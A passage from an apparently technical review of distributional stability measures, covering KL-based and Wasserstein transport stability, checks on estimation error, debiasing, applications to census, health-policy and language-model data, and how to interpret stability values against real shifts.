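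The queueing results also changed between an earlier version of the paper and the 2024 version, though both used the same tolerance and 100,000 simulated runs. For the first-in-first-out rule, the average cost barely moved, from 2,337 to 2,346, but the stability fell by almost two thirds, from 0.108 to 0.039 nats. The simulator may have changed in ways the text doesn't mention, but a few extreme runs could also explain the drop. The ranking of the three rules stayed the same.

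### Checks on a single sample

With n cases, a finite estimate of stability can't exceed ln n (6.9 nats for 1,000 cases), because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one case. Chance alone can also make the estimate infinite. For exponential delays with a mean of one day and a tolerance of seven days, the true stability is 4.05 nats, but about 40% of samples of 1,000 contain no delay of seven days or more, which makes the estimate infinite. An infinite estimate is credible only if something besides the sample limits the measured quantity, such as a scale with a fixed maximum.

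For finite estimates, the most useful check is the effective sample size under the tilt:

n_eff = (Σ L_i)² / Σ L_i².

The effective sample size, n_eff, is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones. It equals n if the weights are equal and approaches 1 as a single case takes all the weight. The standard error of the stability is √(1/n_eff − 1/n). In the chatbot example, with the raw right-or-wrong cost, a tolerance of 10% and 1,000 prompts, n_eff is 860 and the stability is 0.052 nats with a standard error of 0.013. For a normally distributed cost and a margin of two standard deviations, 1,000 cases have an n_eff of about 18.

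A low n_eff is a clear warning that there is too little data, but n_eff can also be high when there is too little, because it is calculated only from the costs in the sample. With exponential delays and a tolerance above two days, the true E[L²] is infinite, yet every sample gives a finite value. An analyst can get some idea of this risk by deleting the largest cost and recalculating the stability. If the result changes noticeably, adding a cost slightly larger than any recorded would probably change it too.

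Another check is to find the tilt λ at which the largest values begin to dominate the tilted average. *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit* (2023), a study of fluctuations in work and heat, divides the data into blocks and calculates the tilted average in each block for many values of λ. The standard error across blocks rises with λ and peaks roughly where the largest value in each block begins to dominate. Results beyond the peak mostly reflect which extreme values happened to occur. Because each block is smaller than the whole sample, the peak comes at a lower λ than it would for the whole sample, so the check is cautious.

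An analyst can calculate an interval around the estimate with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws n cases from the recorded ones, with replacement, and recalculates the stability each time. If parcels sent on the same day depend on each other, the analyst should resample whole days. To compare two systems tested on the same cases, the analyst should use the same resampled cases for both and record which system is more stable each time.

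Rohwer and colleagues advise against standard error bars once λ passes half the critical tilt, and suggest repeated samples or the bootstrap instead. The bootstrap is a doubtful remedy because it never draws a cost larger than the largest recorded one, and about 37% of resamples leave that one out. It is also unreliable for averages of a variable with infinite variance, and exp(λR) has infinite variance in this range if the tail is gamma-like. Splitting a large sample into separate parts avoids resampling, but it gives the error for a sample the size of one part.

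These checks work best on the plot of stability against tolerance. The calculation for each point already produces the weights, so finding n_eff there takes little extra work. The analyst can then end the curve where n_eff becomes too low and see whether it still covers the tolerance that users care about. If it doesn't, the analyst can collect more data, particularly on bad cases, or report only that the stability is at least the value at a lower tolerance on the curve, since stability never falls as the tolerance rises.

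### Error from a fitted conditional risk

If only the core variables may change, errors in the estimated conditional risk r(Z) can matter more than you would expect from the sample size. For model A, restricting the shift to the mix of prompts made the measure more relevant to the hospital but much harder to estimate. The estimated stability was 0.309 nats, but a test of 1,000 prompts includes only 50 medical ones, so their failure rate of 30% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If the true rate were one standard error higher, the stability would be 0.20 nats, and if it were one lower, 0.50. Uncertainty about the failure rates and the mix together gives the stability a standard error of about 0.14 nats, while uncertainty about the mix alone would give only 0.035.

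When a machine-learning model estimates r(Z), its errors can also bias the estimated stability. Suppose the conditional risk is roughly normally distributed across cases, with a mean 10 percentage points below the tolerance and a standard deviation of 5 points. The stability is then 2 nats. Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points make the risk seem more variable and lower the estimate to 1.6 nats. But many models shrink their predictions towards the overall average to avoid fitting noise. If this reduces the standard deviation from 5 points to 4, the estimate rises to 3.1 nats. The upward bias is more dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is.

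Sample splitting, as in the health survey, does not remove the bias from shrinkage. Spini removes most of it with a debiased estimator, which uses the recorded outcomes to correct the fitted values. He derived it for the effects of policies. For a system whose cost R_i is known in every case, the same idea replaces the average of exp(λr̂) with

(1/n) × Σ exp(λr̂_i) × [1 + λ(R_i − r̂_i)],

where r̂_i is the fitted risk. If the fitted risk is slightly too low for some group, the recorded costs in that group exceed it on average, and the term in brackets adds back what is missing. The correction cancels errors in r̂ to first order and leaves only their squares. If the errors in r̂ shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the squares shrink faster than n^(−1/2), so the final estimate keeps the usual square-root rate.

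Spini combines this with cross-fitting. He divides the data into several parts, fits the model on all but one, applies it to the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Every case then contributes to the final estimate, but its prediction comes from a model fitted without it. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also describe a debiased version of their variable-specific s-value. Subbaswamy and colleagues sought the same square-root rate for their worst subsamples, using the correction that Li and colleagues dispute.

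Debiasing does not remove ordinary sampling error, which can be large. Using data from the Oregon experiment, Spini estimated how far the mix of recipients would have to shift to eliminate each effect of offering health insurance. The last column below gives a lower limit with 95% confidence, calculated as his estimate minus 1.645 standard errors.

| Outcome | Stability, nats | Standard error | Lower limit |
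|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits | 0.424 | 0.152 | 0.17 |
| Pap tests | 0.173 | 0.047 | 0.10 |
| Mammograms | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.07 |
| Borrowing money or skipping bills | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0 |

The last three results have similar estimated stability, but their standard errors differ. The data support some stability for the effect on Pap tests but can't rule out that a tiny shift would eliminate the effect on borrowing. Spini recommends concentrating on the lower limit, because overestimating stability makes a conclusion seem safer than it is, while underestimating it is merely cautious. The limit of 0 for borrowing is only a rough guide, because stability can't be negative and the normal approximation behind these limits is therefore poor near zero.

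## Allow for inputs that the data do not contain

Stability based on KL divergence covers only shifts that change how often the recorded cases occur. It leaves out a blurred scan, a faulty blood reading or a question in unfamiliar words unless the test data already contain an identical case. In *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) extend stability to cover such changes, which they call data corruptions. They argue that real shifts often combine corruptions with a change in the mix of cases, and they cite studies of models that handled a new mix but failed on corrupted data.

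### Moving cases instead of reweighting them

Suppose a clinic's model refers patients for more tests when a blood reading is above 10 units. In the test data, half of the readings are 8 and half are 12. A new analyser reads one unit too high, so the readings become 9 and 13. The KL divergence of the new data from the old is infinite because the old data had no readings of 9 or 13. It would also be infinite if the analyser were wrong by 0.01 units or by 1,000.

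Optimal transport measures the same change by how far the readings have to move. A transport plan states how much of each old value goes to each new value. One plan moves 8 to 9 and 12 to 13, for an average squared distance of 1. Another moves 8 to 13 and 12 to 9, for an average of 17. Only the cheapest plan counts. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p(P, Q) = (lowest average of distance^p over all plans)^(1/p).

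W_p is unrelated to the worst-case loss, W(ρ). W₂ is 1 for the faulty analyser and would be 0.01 if the error were 0.01 units. A higher order p gives more weight to long moves. If 1% of readings move by 10 units and the rest stay put, W₁ is 0.1 but W₂ is 1, the same as if every reading had moved by one unit. W_∞ is the longest single move, which most adversarial tests of image classifiers limit.

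Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, look for the smallest change that gives a feature a chosen mean, as Bachoc and colleagues do, but they measure the change with W₂. The solution is to add the same amount to the feature's value in every record. To raise the average age by five years, their method makes everyone five years older, whereas Bachoc and colleagues' method would leave the ages alone and give older people more weight.

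Transport is an awkward way to describe a change in the mix. To raise the courier's share of foreign parcels from 20% to 40%, a transport plan has to turn 200 of the 1,000 parcels from domestic to foreign, and the distance depends on how the firm happens to code destinations. A measure that handles both new inputs and changes in the mix needs both transport and reweighting.

### A price for each kind of change

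Blanchet and colleagues start every recorded case x with a weight of 1. The new distribution may give it another weight, w, and replace it with an altered version, x′. Altering it costs θ₁ per unit of squared distance d(x, x′), multiplied by the weight. Changing its weight costs θ₂ × (w ln w − w + 1). Transport stability is the lowest total price at which the average cost reaches the tolerance:

T_y = inf { E[θ₁ w d(x, x′) + θ₂(w ln w − w + 1)] : E[w] = 1 and E[w R(x′)] ≥ y }.

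Because the weights average 1, the second term of the shift measure is θ₂ times the KL divergence of the reweighting. Each case's true outcome, or label, has to stay the same. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) had already combined cases and weights in this way to find worst-case losses under a fixed limit on the shift.

If θ₁ is infinite, no case can be altered, and T_y is θ₂ times the ordinary stability. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights stay at 1 and only alterations remain. If both are finite, the nearest failing distribution uses whichever mixture of altering and reweighting has the lowest total penalty.

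The calculation again comes down to one unknown. As in the earlier derivation, a price λ rewards a higher average cost. The terms that involve the alteration of a single case are then w × [θ₁d(x, x′) − λR(x′)]. The weight multiplies the whole bracket, so the best alteration is the same whatever the weight. One can therefore choose the alteration first, by calculating

S_λ(x) = max over x′ of { λR(x′) − θ₁d(x, x′) }.

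From there the derivation proceeds as before, with S_λ(x) in place of λR, and the result is

T_y = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − θ₂ ln E[exp(S_λ(x)/θ₂)] }.

In the nearest distribution in which the model fails, each altered case has a weight proportional to exp(S_λ(x)/θ₂). This exponential tilt depends on the loss a case could reach if altered, as well as its original loss.

Blanchet and colleagues prove the duality behind this formula when the inputs and weights lie in a closed and bounded region and the tolerance is below the highest possible loss. Their appendix has a version for finite samples that assumes a tolerance below the present average loss. The stability would then be zero, so that condition should probably also refer to the highest possible loss. In *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport*, Chen and Roth (2026) prove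 a similar duality for the worst-case loss without a bounded region, but under other conditions, including a limit on how much of the loss can come from rare, extreme cases.

When the cost rises in a straight line with the input, the inner problem has an exact solution. Suppose each unit of input adds a minutes of delay. Moving the input by t units gains λat and costs θ₁t², so the best move is λa/(2θ₁) and the net gain is λ²a²/(4θ₁) for every case. If the delays are also normally distributed, the dual formula gives

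T_y = (y − mean)² / (a²/θ₁ + 2 × variance/θ₂).

Each term in the denominator corresponds to one way to fail, and each lowers the stability. For example, take a mean delay of 10 minutes, a standard deviation of 4 and a tolerance of 14, with θ₂ = 1. Reweighting alone gives a stability of 0.5. If a is 1 and θ₁ is 1/32, alteration alone also gives 0.5. When both are possible, the stability falls to 0.25, and each raises the average delay by two minutes. For losses made up of several linear pieces, such as the one used in support vector machines, Blanchet and colleagues turn the problem into a convex program that standard software can solve.

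### The distance to a mistake

With a right-or-wrong cost, ordinary stability ranks systems exactly as accuracy does. Transport stability can distinguish two systems with the same accuracy, because it also depends on how close the correct answers are to being wrong. Let d*(x) be the squared distance from a case to the nearest input with the same label that the model gets wrong, which is zero if the model is already wrong. Then

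S_λ(x) = max(0, λ − θ₁d*(x)).

A case either moves just far enough to become an error or doesn't move at all, because a shorter move adds to the size of the shift without producing an error.

Suppose the clinic tests its model on 100 patients and the model misclassifies 5. Of the 95 it classifies correctly, 15 have readings one unit from the threshold and 80 have readings three units away. The tolerance is an error rate of 20%, and both penalties are 1.

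| Changes allowed | Nearest failing distribution | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | The 5 errors get a weight of 4, everyone else 0.84 | 0.140 |
| Alteration only | All 15 borderline readings move by one unit | 0.150 |
| Both | The 5 errors get a weight of 2.5, everyone else 0.92, and 54% of the borderline readings move | 0.118 |

A second model also misclassifies 5 patients, but the other 95 have readings three units from the threshold. Its ordinary stability is 0.140, the same as the first model's. Its transport stability is also 0.140, because moving a reading three units carries a penalty of 9, so the smallest shift that makes the model fail never includes such a move. The first model is more fragile, even though the two have the same error rate.

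### Searching for the worst alteration

For a neural network there is usually no formula for the best alteration. Blanchet and colleagues search for it in a loop:

1. Start with the recorded inputs and λ = 1.
2. Keep λ fixed and take several gradient steps that change each input to increase λR(x′) − θ₁d(x, x′).
3. Keep the altered inputs fixed and take one gradient step in λ to increase the value of the dual formula.
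4. Repeat until the weighted average cost settles at the tolerance.

The inner steps are the same as in adversarial training, which makes a model robust by training it on deliberately harmful inputs. Adversarial training changes the model in the outer step, whereas this procedure changes only λ. The procedure converges to the right answer if the inner search is nearly optimal. This is easier to achieve when θ₁ is large, because the penalty on distance then outweighs the bumps in the loss and leaves a single peak. When θ₁ is small, there can be many peaks, and the search may stop at a low one.

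A poor inner search makes the system look more stable than it is. If the search misses the most harmful alteration, S_λ is too low, which makes the expression in the dual formula too high at every λ. An error in λ lowers the estimate, as it does with ordinary stability, but an error in the alterations raises it, so when both are possible the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Step 3 keeps adjusting λ until the average cost under the alterations it has found equals the tolerance, so the average would settle there even if the inner search were poor. Blanchet and colleagues report that it always did settle there and take this as a sign that the procedure is reliable, but a better check is to run a second, stronger search and see whether the stability falls.

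Such a check can make a large difference. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) tested image classifiers against shifts within a fixed W₂ budget. One classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 84.59% accurate on the original images. An existing attack reduced its accuracy to 46.71%. When they gave that attack more candidate images and chose how much weight to move to each, accuracy fell to 31.42%. A new search, which looks for nearby misclassified images and then narrows in on the decision boundary by repeated halving, reduced it to 25.19%. An analyst with a tolerance of 60% error who relied on the first attack would have concluded that the model could withstand the whole budget, when a much smaller shift was enough to make it fail.

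### Results on artificial and census data

In their first example, Blanchet and colleagues drew 100 points from each of two bell-shaped distributions, centred at (2, 2) and (−1, −1), and fitted a logistic regression to separate them. The average cross-entropy (logarithmic) loss was 0.1, and the tolerance was 0.5. They varied the two penalties, θ₁ and θ₂, while keeping 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ equal to 5. With reweighting alone, a few points near the boundary received most of the weight. With alteration alone, many points had to move a long way. With both penalties at 0.4, the points moved moderately and no small group received most of the weight.

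They repeated the example with a right-or-wrong loss, an error rate of 1% and a tolerance of 30%. Only two of the 200 points were errors, so reweighting alone would have to give each a weight of 30 to reach the tolerance. A result that depends on two points is hard to trust, and allowing alterations here makes the estimate depend less on which errors happened to occur.

The main experiment used American census survey data from California, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Blanchet and colleagues trained small neural networks on 2,000 people and evaluated them on another 2,000. They compared three kinds of training:

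- Ordinary training minimises the average loss.
- Adversarial training minimises the average loss after each input has moved in its most harmful direction, less a penalty for the squared distance.
- Tilted training minimises the logarithm of the average of exp(loss/t), for a chosen t, which gives more influence to people with high losses.

Both robust methods produced clearly more stable models than ordinary training. Adversarial training did better when the shift could only alter cases, and tilted training did better when it could only reweight them. The pattern was similar for predicting public health insurance in California and deaths among 6,882 Covid patients in Brazil. Estimates varied more from run to run as θ₁ grew, mostly because the evaluation sample contained different cases each time. This fits the earlier finding that reweighting relies on a few extreme costs.

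The results confirm that the measure responds to each kind of shift as intended, but they are weak evidence that it predicts real failures. Adversarial training minimises an average of the same form as S_λ, and tilted training minimises the logarithm in the dual formula, so each method did best on the test that matched its training objective. The tolerance, a cross-entropy of 3.0, was also extreme. At that level the model typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 5%, whereas guessing 50% for everyone would score 0.69. Users would have withdrawn the model long before then, and a ranking at 3.0 may not hold at a tolerance they would choose.

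Cross-entropy is also a doubtful choice because it can rank models differently from the error rate. Le and colleagues prove that a model with no errors anywhere within a Wasserstein budget can still have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than a model that gets almost everything wrong. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the one with the lower cross-entropy had the higher error rate. The right-or-wrong loss is therefore a better choice when the concern is errors, even though it makes the search harder.

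### One feature at a time

To find which feature a model depends on most, Blanchet and colleagues allow changes to one feature at a time and put an infinite penalty on changes to any other. A low score means that small changes to the feature, together with reweighting, can make the model fail. They used 0-1 loss, a tolerance of 40% error, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25.

In the income data, the neural network was most sensitive to the indicator for being American Indian. For the logistic regression, that indicator came second, after the one for working in farming. Blanchet and colleagues therefore checked accuracy by race and found that the network was right for 82% of people overall but only 72% in the racial group it served worst. They then retrained the network adversarially in two ways, altering either all the racial features or only the American Indian indicator. Altering only that indicator gave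 the highest accuracy for the worst-served group in a further 5,000 cases, and the same happened in the insurance data.

In the Covid data, age was among the most sensitive features. The logistic regression tended to predict survival for young patients and death for old ones, whatever their symptoms. This gave high accuracy in both groups but a low F1 score, which also reflects how well a model finds the rarer outcome. Training a separate model for each age group raised the F1 score considerably for the youngest and oldest patients.

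The method is useful for deciding where to look, and in these examples looking there led to better models. But a sensitive racial indicator does not by itself show that a model is unfair, and the worst-served group may not be the one with the most sensitive indicator. A rare category's influence may also be unreliable in a model trained on only 2,000 people. The data record each race as a separate yes-or-no feature, so switching one on while holding the others fixed can produce a combination of answers that the survey's coding would not allow.

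Comparing feature scores between models can also mislead. Because θ₂ is finite, reweighting alone can make a model fail, and no feature can score higher than the shift this requires. In the insurance data, the neural network was 71% accurate and the logistic regression 67%. Raising their error rates to 40% by reweighting requires shifts of 0.0069 and 0.0027 respectively, so even a feature that the logistic regression ignores could not score above 0.0027. Blanchet and colleagues conclude that the network was less sensitive to its inputs in this task, but its higher accuracy could explain much of the difference in scores. Setting θ₂ to infinity would remove this effect.

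### Choosing the prices and the distance

Multiplying θ₁ and θ₂ by the same number multiplies every system's stability by that number, so a ranking depends only on their ratio. Changing the ratio can reverse the ranking. Suppose two systems both have a mean delay of 10 minutes and a tolerance of 14 minutes, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 minutes. One extra unit of traffic adds one minute to the first system's delay and two minutes to the second's. With θ₂ = 1, the second system is more stable if θ₁ is above 1/8, and the first is more stable if θ₁ is below it. The first and second systems score 0.48 and 1.33 at θ₁ = 1, and 0.31 and 0.18 at θ₁ = 0.05.

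Blanchet and colleagues don't offer a rule for choosing the ratio, and their condition that 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ equals 5 sets only the overall scale. Choosing the ratio is similar to choosing a shift budget, which measuring stability was supposed to avoid. An analyst can plot the score for a range of ratios, as for a range of tolerances, and see whether the ranking of the systems changes.

For physical measurements, ordinary measurement error gives a natural ratio of θ₁ to θ₂. If repeated readings of the same sample are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, shifting their mean by δ changes the distribution by δ²/(2σ²) nats. Setting θ₂ = 1 and θ₁ = 1/(2σ²) therefore measures alteration and reweighting in the same unit, and by the chain rule their weighted sum is itself a KL divergence. If the clinic's repeated readings have a standard deviation of one unit, the first model's stability is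 0.068 nats. If the standard deviation is half a unit, the smallest shift that makes the model fail uses reweighting alone, and the stability returns to 0.140 nats.

Analysts also need to choose the distance carefully. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared distance by 10,000, so they have to put features on comparable scales first. Even then, squared distance treats a change of one standard deviation in age as equivalent to one in income, though clerks may misreport incomes far more often than ages. Giving each feature its own weight would allow for this, but analysts would then have to set every weight.

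The fixed labels limit which shifts the measure can describe. If an analyser misreads a healthy patient's blood, the patient is still healthy, and a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. But if the blood itself has changed, the patient may be ill, and changing the answer may be correct. Similarly, a model may be right to predict a higher income if someone's record gains five years of education. Monteiro and Loubes avoid this problem by reporting only how the predictions change, because altered records have no true labels to calculate an error rate from. Transport stability is therefore best suited to noise, measurement error and rewording, where the correct answer stays the same. It is of little use for new kinds of case, such as a disease that no patient in the data had.

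### Language and image models

Squared distance is not meaningful for text, and an arbitrary change can turn a question into nonsense. In *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Liu, Li and colleagues adapt the method by searching only among rewordings. One language model writes several harder versions of each question. GPT-4 then rejects any version that is no longer the same question and judges whether the model under test answers the others correctly. The penalty for a rewording depends on how similar its meaning is to the original's, measured by a separate model, and on how much its length has changed. Because the list of rewordings is finite, the inner maximum can be found by comparing them.

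(As printed, the price increases with similarity, so leaving a question unchanged would cost more than changing its meaning slightly. The formula should presumably use one minus the similarity.)

Liu and colleagues tested eight open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on 1,000 general questions. These models are now several generations old. Their ranking changed with the ratio of the penalties and with the tolerance, and it often differed from a ranking by how frequently rewordings produced wrong answers. This supports reporting a curve instead of one score. But the search covers only rewordings generated by one fairly weak model, so the true stability may be much lower. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its mistakes count as failures or successes of the model under test.

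*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It applies several kinds of change to prompts at increasing severity and looks for a "Collapse Point", using a threshold of 80% of each model's own baseline. This needs no optimisation and is easy to explain, but a relative threshold again gives the weaker model the looser tolerance. The test also covers only the changes its designers chose, and a smaller change of another kind might do more harm.

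Recent theory on image generators mostly starts from a fixed amount of shift. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026), for instance, considers every distribution within a chosen W₂ distance of the reference data. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) gives a bound that one can turn round to start from a tolerance. The bound concerns how often a score, such as a rating of how strongly an image shows some concept, crosses a threshold. Between two distributions, that rate can change by at most

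L/(2ρ) × W₁ + the share of cases within ρ of the threshold before the shift + the same share after it,

where L is the most that the score can change per unit of input and ρ is here a margin chosen by the analyst. For example, if L = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 2% of cases are within the margin both before and after, the rate can't rise by 15 percentage points unless W₁ is at least 0.11. This is a lower limit on the size of a failing shift, and unlike the result of an imperfect search it can't make a system look too safe. But it relies on the share of borderline cases after the shift, which nobody knows in advance, and for a large neural network the provable value of L is often so high that the limit is close to zero.

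## Judge whether the change that causes failure is likely

In the chatbot example, model A has a stability of 0.309 nats at a tolerance of 10%, so its failure rate stays below 10% under any smaller change in the mix of prompts. Anyone deciding whether to use the model also needs to know whether a larger change is likely. Because they fixed the tolerance, they didn't have to choose a shift size in nats at the start, but they now have to interpret what a shift of 0.309 nats means.

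### Read the nearest failing distribution

It is easiest to start with the change behind the stability value and ignore the value itself. Model A has a stability of 0.309 nats and reaches the tolerance when medical prompts grow from 5% to about 29% of the total. That value is the same for a company that answers general questions, which may never see such a mix, and for a hospital, which would probably see it on the first day.

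When there are many variables, the analyst can compare their averages under the baseline and under the nearest failing distribution. Spini did this for the Oregon experiment, in which the offer of health insurance reduced the share of people with out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.8 percentage points. The smallest shift that would eliminate this effect is 0.327 nats.

| Characteristic | Share in the experiment | Share in the nearest distribution with no effect |
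|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| More than high school education | 33.3% | 27.9% |
| White | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Over 50 | 33.4% | 29.3% |
| Living in a city | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| Female | 59.4% | 58.4% |

Insurance reduced expenses more among smokers and among older, white and more educated people. The nearest distribution with no effect therefore contains fewer people from these groups, and the share of smokers falls the most.

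These changes all look small, and taken one at a time they account for only about 0.04 of the 0.327 nats. Most of the shift is in how the characteristics combine, so a state could match every share in the right-hand column without losing the effect. To see the rest of the shift, an analyst has to list the combinations that gain the most weight.

*Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* turns the comparison of averages into a score for each input. The analyst sets a condition on the output, finds the closest distribution that meets it, derives the weights and measures how far each input has moved. If the condition is that the average cost reaches the tolerance, and KL divergence measures closeness, the stability calculation has already produced the weights. (The paper itself uses the Wasserstein distance, because that allows conditions on more kinds of risk measure.) For an input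 whose average rises, the score is

(average under the new weights − baseline average) / (largest rise that the same weights could produce).

To find the denominator, the analyst reassigns the weights so that the largest weights go to the cases with the highest input values. If the average falls, the analyst divides by the largest possible fall and makes the score negative. Scores therefore run from −1 to 1 and can be compared across inputs with different units.

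For the courier with a tolerance of three days, the 200 foreign parcels each have a statistical weight of 2 and the 800 domestic ones 0.75. Suppose half of the foreign parcels and a quarter of the domestic ones are heavy. Weighting then raises the share of heavy parcels from 30% to 35%. If all 200 large weights had gone to heavy parcels, the share would have risen to 47.5%, so heaviness scores 5/17.5, or 0.29, while being foreign scores 1. Heavy parcels are no slower than light ones with the same destination. Their share rises only because foreign parcels are more often heavy, so a positive score doesn't mean that an input causes failures.

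### Turn the number into a share of cases

Stability also limits how large a badly served group can be. A subgroup that makes up a share p of the cases and has an average cost of at least y is itself a failing distribution, ln(1/p) nats from the baseline. As with the buffered probability, the stability can be no larger than that, so

p ≤ exp(−I_y).

For model A, the bound is exp(−0.309), or 73%. If only the category affects which prompts belong to a group, no group that makes up more than 73% of prompts has a failure rate of 10% or more. The largest group with a failure rate that high makes up 22.8% of prompts and consists of all the medical and technical prompts plus about 3.5% of the everyday ones. The bound is loose because dropping most cases entirely is a much larger shift than tilting the weights. With a normally distributed cost and a margin of one standard deviation, the bound is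 61% and the true share is 38%.

Someone who has the losses should therefore calculate the exact share, which is the buffered probability. The bound is useful when a publication gives only the stability. For example, Spini's 0.327 nats implies that no group defined by the six characteristics and larger than 72% of the participants had an average effect of zero or worse.

Both figures cover only the groups in the data. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), which applies the subgroup approach to the effects of policies, warns that its guarantee means little unless the study includes varied subpopulations. If no doctors took part in testing the chatbot, even a reassuring share is no evidence of how well it would serve them.

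A stability in nats also indicates how many cases are needed to detect a shift that causes failure. Spini simulated samples from the low-income, uninsured population of several states and tested, at the 5% level, whether their mix of characteristics differed from the experiment's. Texas differs by 0.188 nats, and the test detected this 80% of the time with 78 people and 99% of the time with 146. California differs by 0.366 nats, and the same detection rates took 41 and 74 people. A shift of 0.327 nats should therefore be detectable with a sample of about 50. This is a rough guide, because the test relies on an approximation that is poor when a few dozen people are spread over dozens of groups.

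High stability therefore also makes any shift large enough to cause failure easy to notice. By contrast, the least stable result in Oregon was the effect on hospital stays, at 0.003 nats. Even an observer who knew exactly which shift to look for would need data on about 1,500 people to reach odds of 100 to 1 that it had happened.

### Compare it with shifts that have happened

Devaux and Egami built a set of benchmarks from real surveys and included them in the software package *exr* (2022), which measures how well the result of an experiment would hold up in other populations. Their measure, external robustness, is the s-value subtracted from 1:

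external robustness = 1 − exp(−I),

where I is the smallest KL divergence that brings the average effect to zero. It runs from 0 for a result that the slightest shift would overturn to 1 for one that no shift in the chosen variables can overturn.

The benchmark of 0.14 comes from comparing large American surveys with one another, such as the American National Election Studies and the Cooperative Election Study. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann report in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* that exp(−KL) was 0.86 on average across pairs of surveys, and 1 − 0.86 is 0.14. The other benchmark, 0.57, reflects the larger gap between national surveys and samples of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where many researchers recruit participants. In nats, the two benchmarks are 0.15 and 0.84. (An average of exp(−KL) gives less influence to large shifts, so the average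 divergence between surveys is at least 0.15 nats and may be higher.)

In the package's worked example, which uses the job-training data, external robustness is 0.35, or 0.43 nats. The result could withstand a shift like the one between two national surveys, but not necessarily one as large as the gap between a national survey and a sample of online workers. The score falls to 0 after the package allows for sampling error, because the 95% confidence interval for the estimated effect (0.070, standard error 0.036) just includes zero. A barely significant result always gets a score near zero after this adjustment, however similar the effect is across groups.

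The package also describes the nearest population in which the programme has no effect.

| Variable | Average in the experiment | Average in the nearest population with no effect | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 10.27 | 9.81 | 0.27 |
| Age | 24.52 | 22.99 | 0.23 |
| Unemployed in 1975 | 40% | 48% | −0.17 |
| Earnings in 1975 (logarithm) | 4.78 | 4.15 | 0.16 |
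| Married | 16% | 10% | 0.16 |
| No degree | 78% | 84% | −0.14 |
| Hispanic | 11% | 12% | −0.04 |
| Black | 80% | 79% | 0.02 |

A variable that has little to do with the effect barely moves in the nearest failing distribution, because moving it would enlarge the shift without reducing the effect. The documentation instead treats a small difference as a sign of sensitivity, concluding that the result withstands changes of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in many variables but only changes of less than 0.1 in race. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's results for the same programme, with earnings as the outcome, support the opposite reading. Eliminating the effect by changing the racial mix alone would take a shift of 0.65 nats, while 0.03 nats was enough for age.

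The two benchmarks are a sensible starting point for a social scientist with an American experiment, but they are less relevant to a courier or a hospital, whose own records are a better source. Suppose the chatbot's operator sorts last year's prompts into the same three categories and finds that the mix moved from 80%, 15% and 5% to 75%, 17% and 8%. That is a shift of 0.010 nats, about a thirtieth of model A's stability. Reweighting the test results to the new mix gives a failure rate of 4%. However, one year with little change doesn't rule out a sudden shift, such as one caused by a contract with a chain of clinics.

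### Measure both on the same variables

An observed shift can be compared with a stability only if both refer to the same variables. Suppose the courier increases the share of labels it prints in red from 10% to 90%. Across all the recorded inputs, this is a shift of 1.76 nats, nearly 17 times the stability of 0.105, but the distribution of delays has not changed.

By the chain rule, adding a variable to the comparison adds a term that is zero or positive, so the divergence between two sets of inputs is at least as large as the divergence between the resulting costs. The difference can be large when there are many inputs. If 50 independent inputs each shift by 0.01 nats, the total is 0.5 nats, even if only one of them affects the costs. An analyst who compares that total with a stability calculated from the costs can raise a false alarm.

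Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann avoid this by comparing one variable at a time. In their regression explaining savings rates, the effect of the share of people under 15 would change sign if the distribution of that share shifted by 1.0 nats. They estimate the actual shift at 0.62 nats for Mexico and 1.77 for the United States. The sign should therefore hold in new data from Mexico, but it might not in new data from the United States.

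Leaving out a variable that matters causes the opposite error, because the measured shift is then too small. Spini had this problem with the Oregon experiment, because the stability calculation used six characteristics and the census records all of them except smoking. The divergence from the experiment on the other five was 0.127 nats for Oregon's own eligible population, 0.184 for Texas, 0.410 for New York and 1.61 for Vermont. If smoking adds nothing, 24 states have a divergence below the 0.327 nats needed to eliminate the effect on out-of-pocket expenses. If smoking adds 20% to each state's divergence, 19 states remain below that threshold. If it doubles the divergence, only Oregon, Washington and Colorado remain.

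These counts treat 0.327 as exact, although its standard error is 0.102. Its lower 95% confidence limit is about 0.16 nats, and only the same three states are closer than that, even if smoking adds nothing. Insurance might still reduce out-of-pocket expenses in the other states, but the Oregon data are not enough to guarantee it.

### When nobody is steering the shift

Comparing sizes ignores direction, which also determines whether a shift does harm. Write Q* for the nearest failing distribution. Its weights have the logarithm λR − ln E[exp(λR)], and averaging this over any other distribution Q shows that Q fails exactly when

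KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q*) ≥ I_y.

To cause failure, a shift has to bring the data closer to Q* than to the baseline, by at least the stability. If the courier stops sending parcels abroad, the new mix is 0.223 nats from the baseline and 0.511 from Q*. It is closer to the baseline, so this change would not cause failure.

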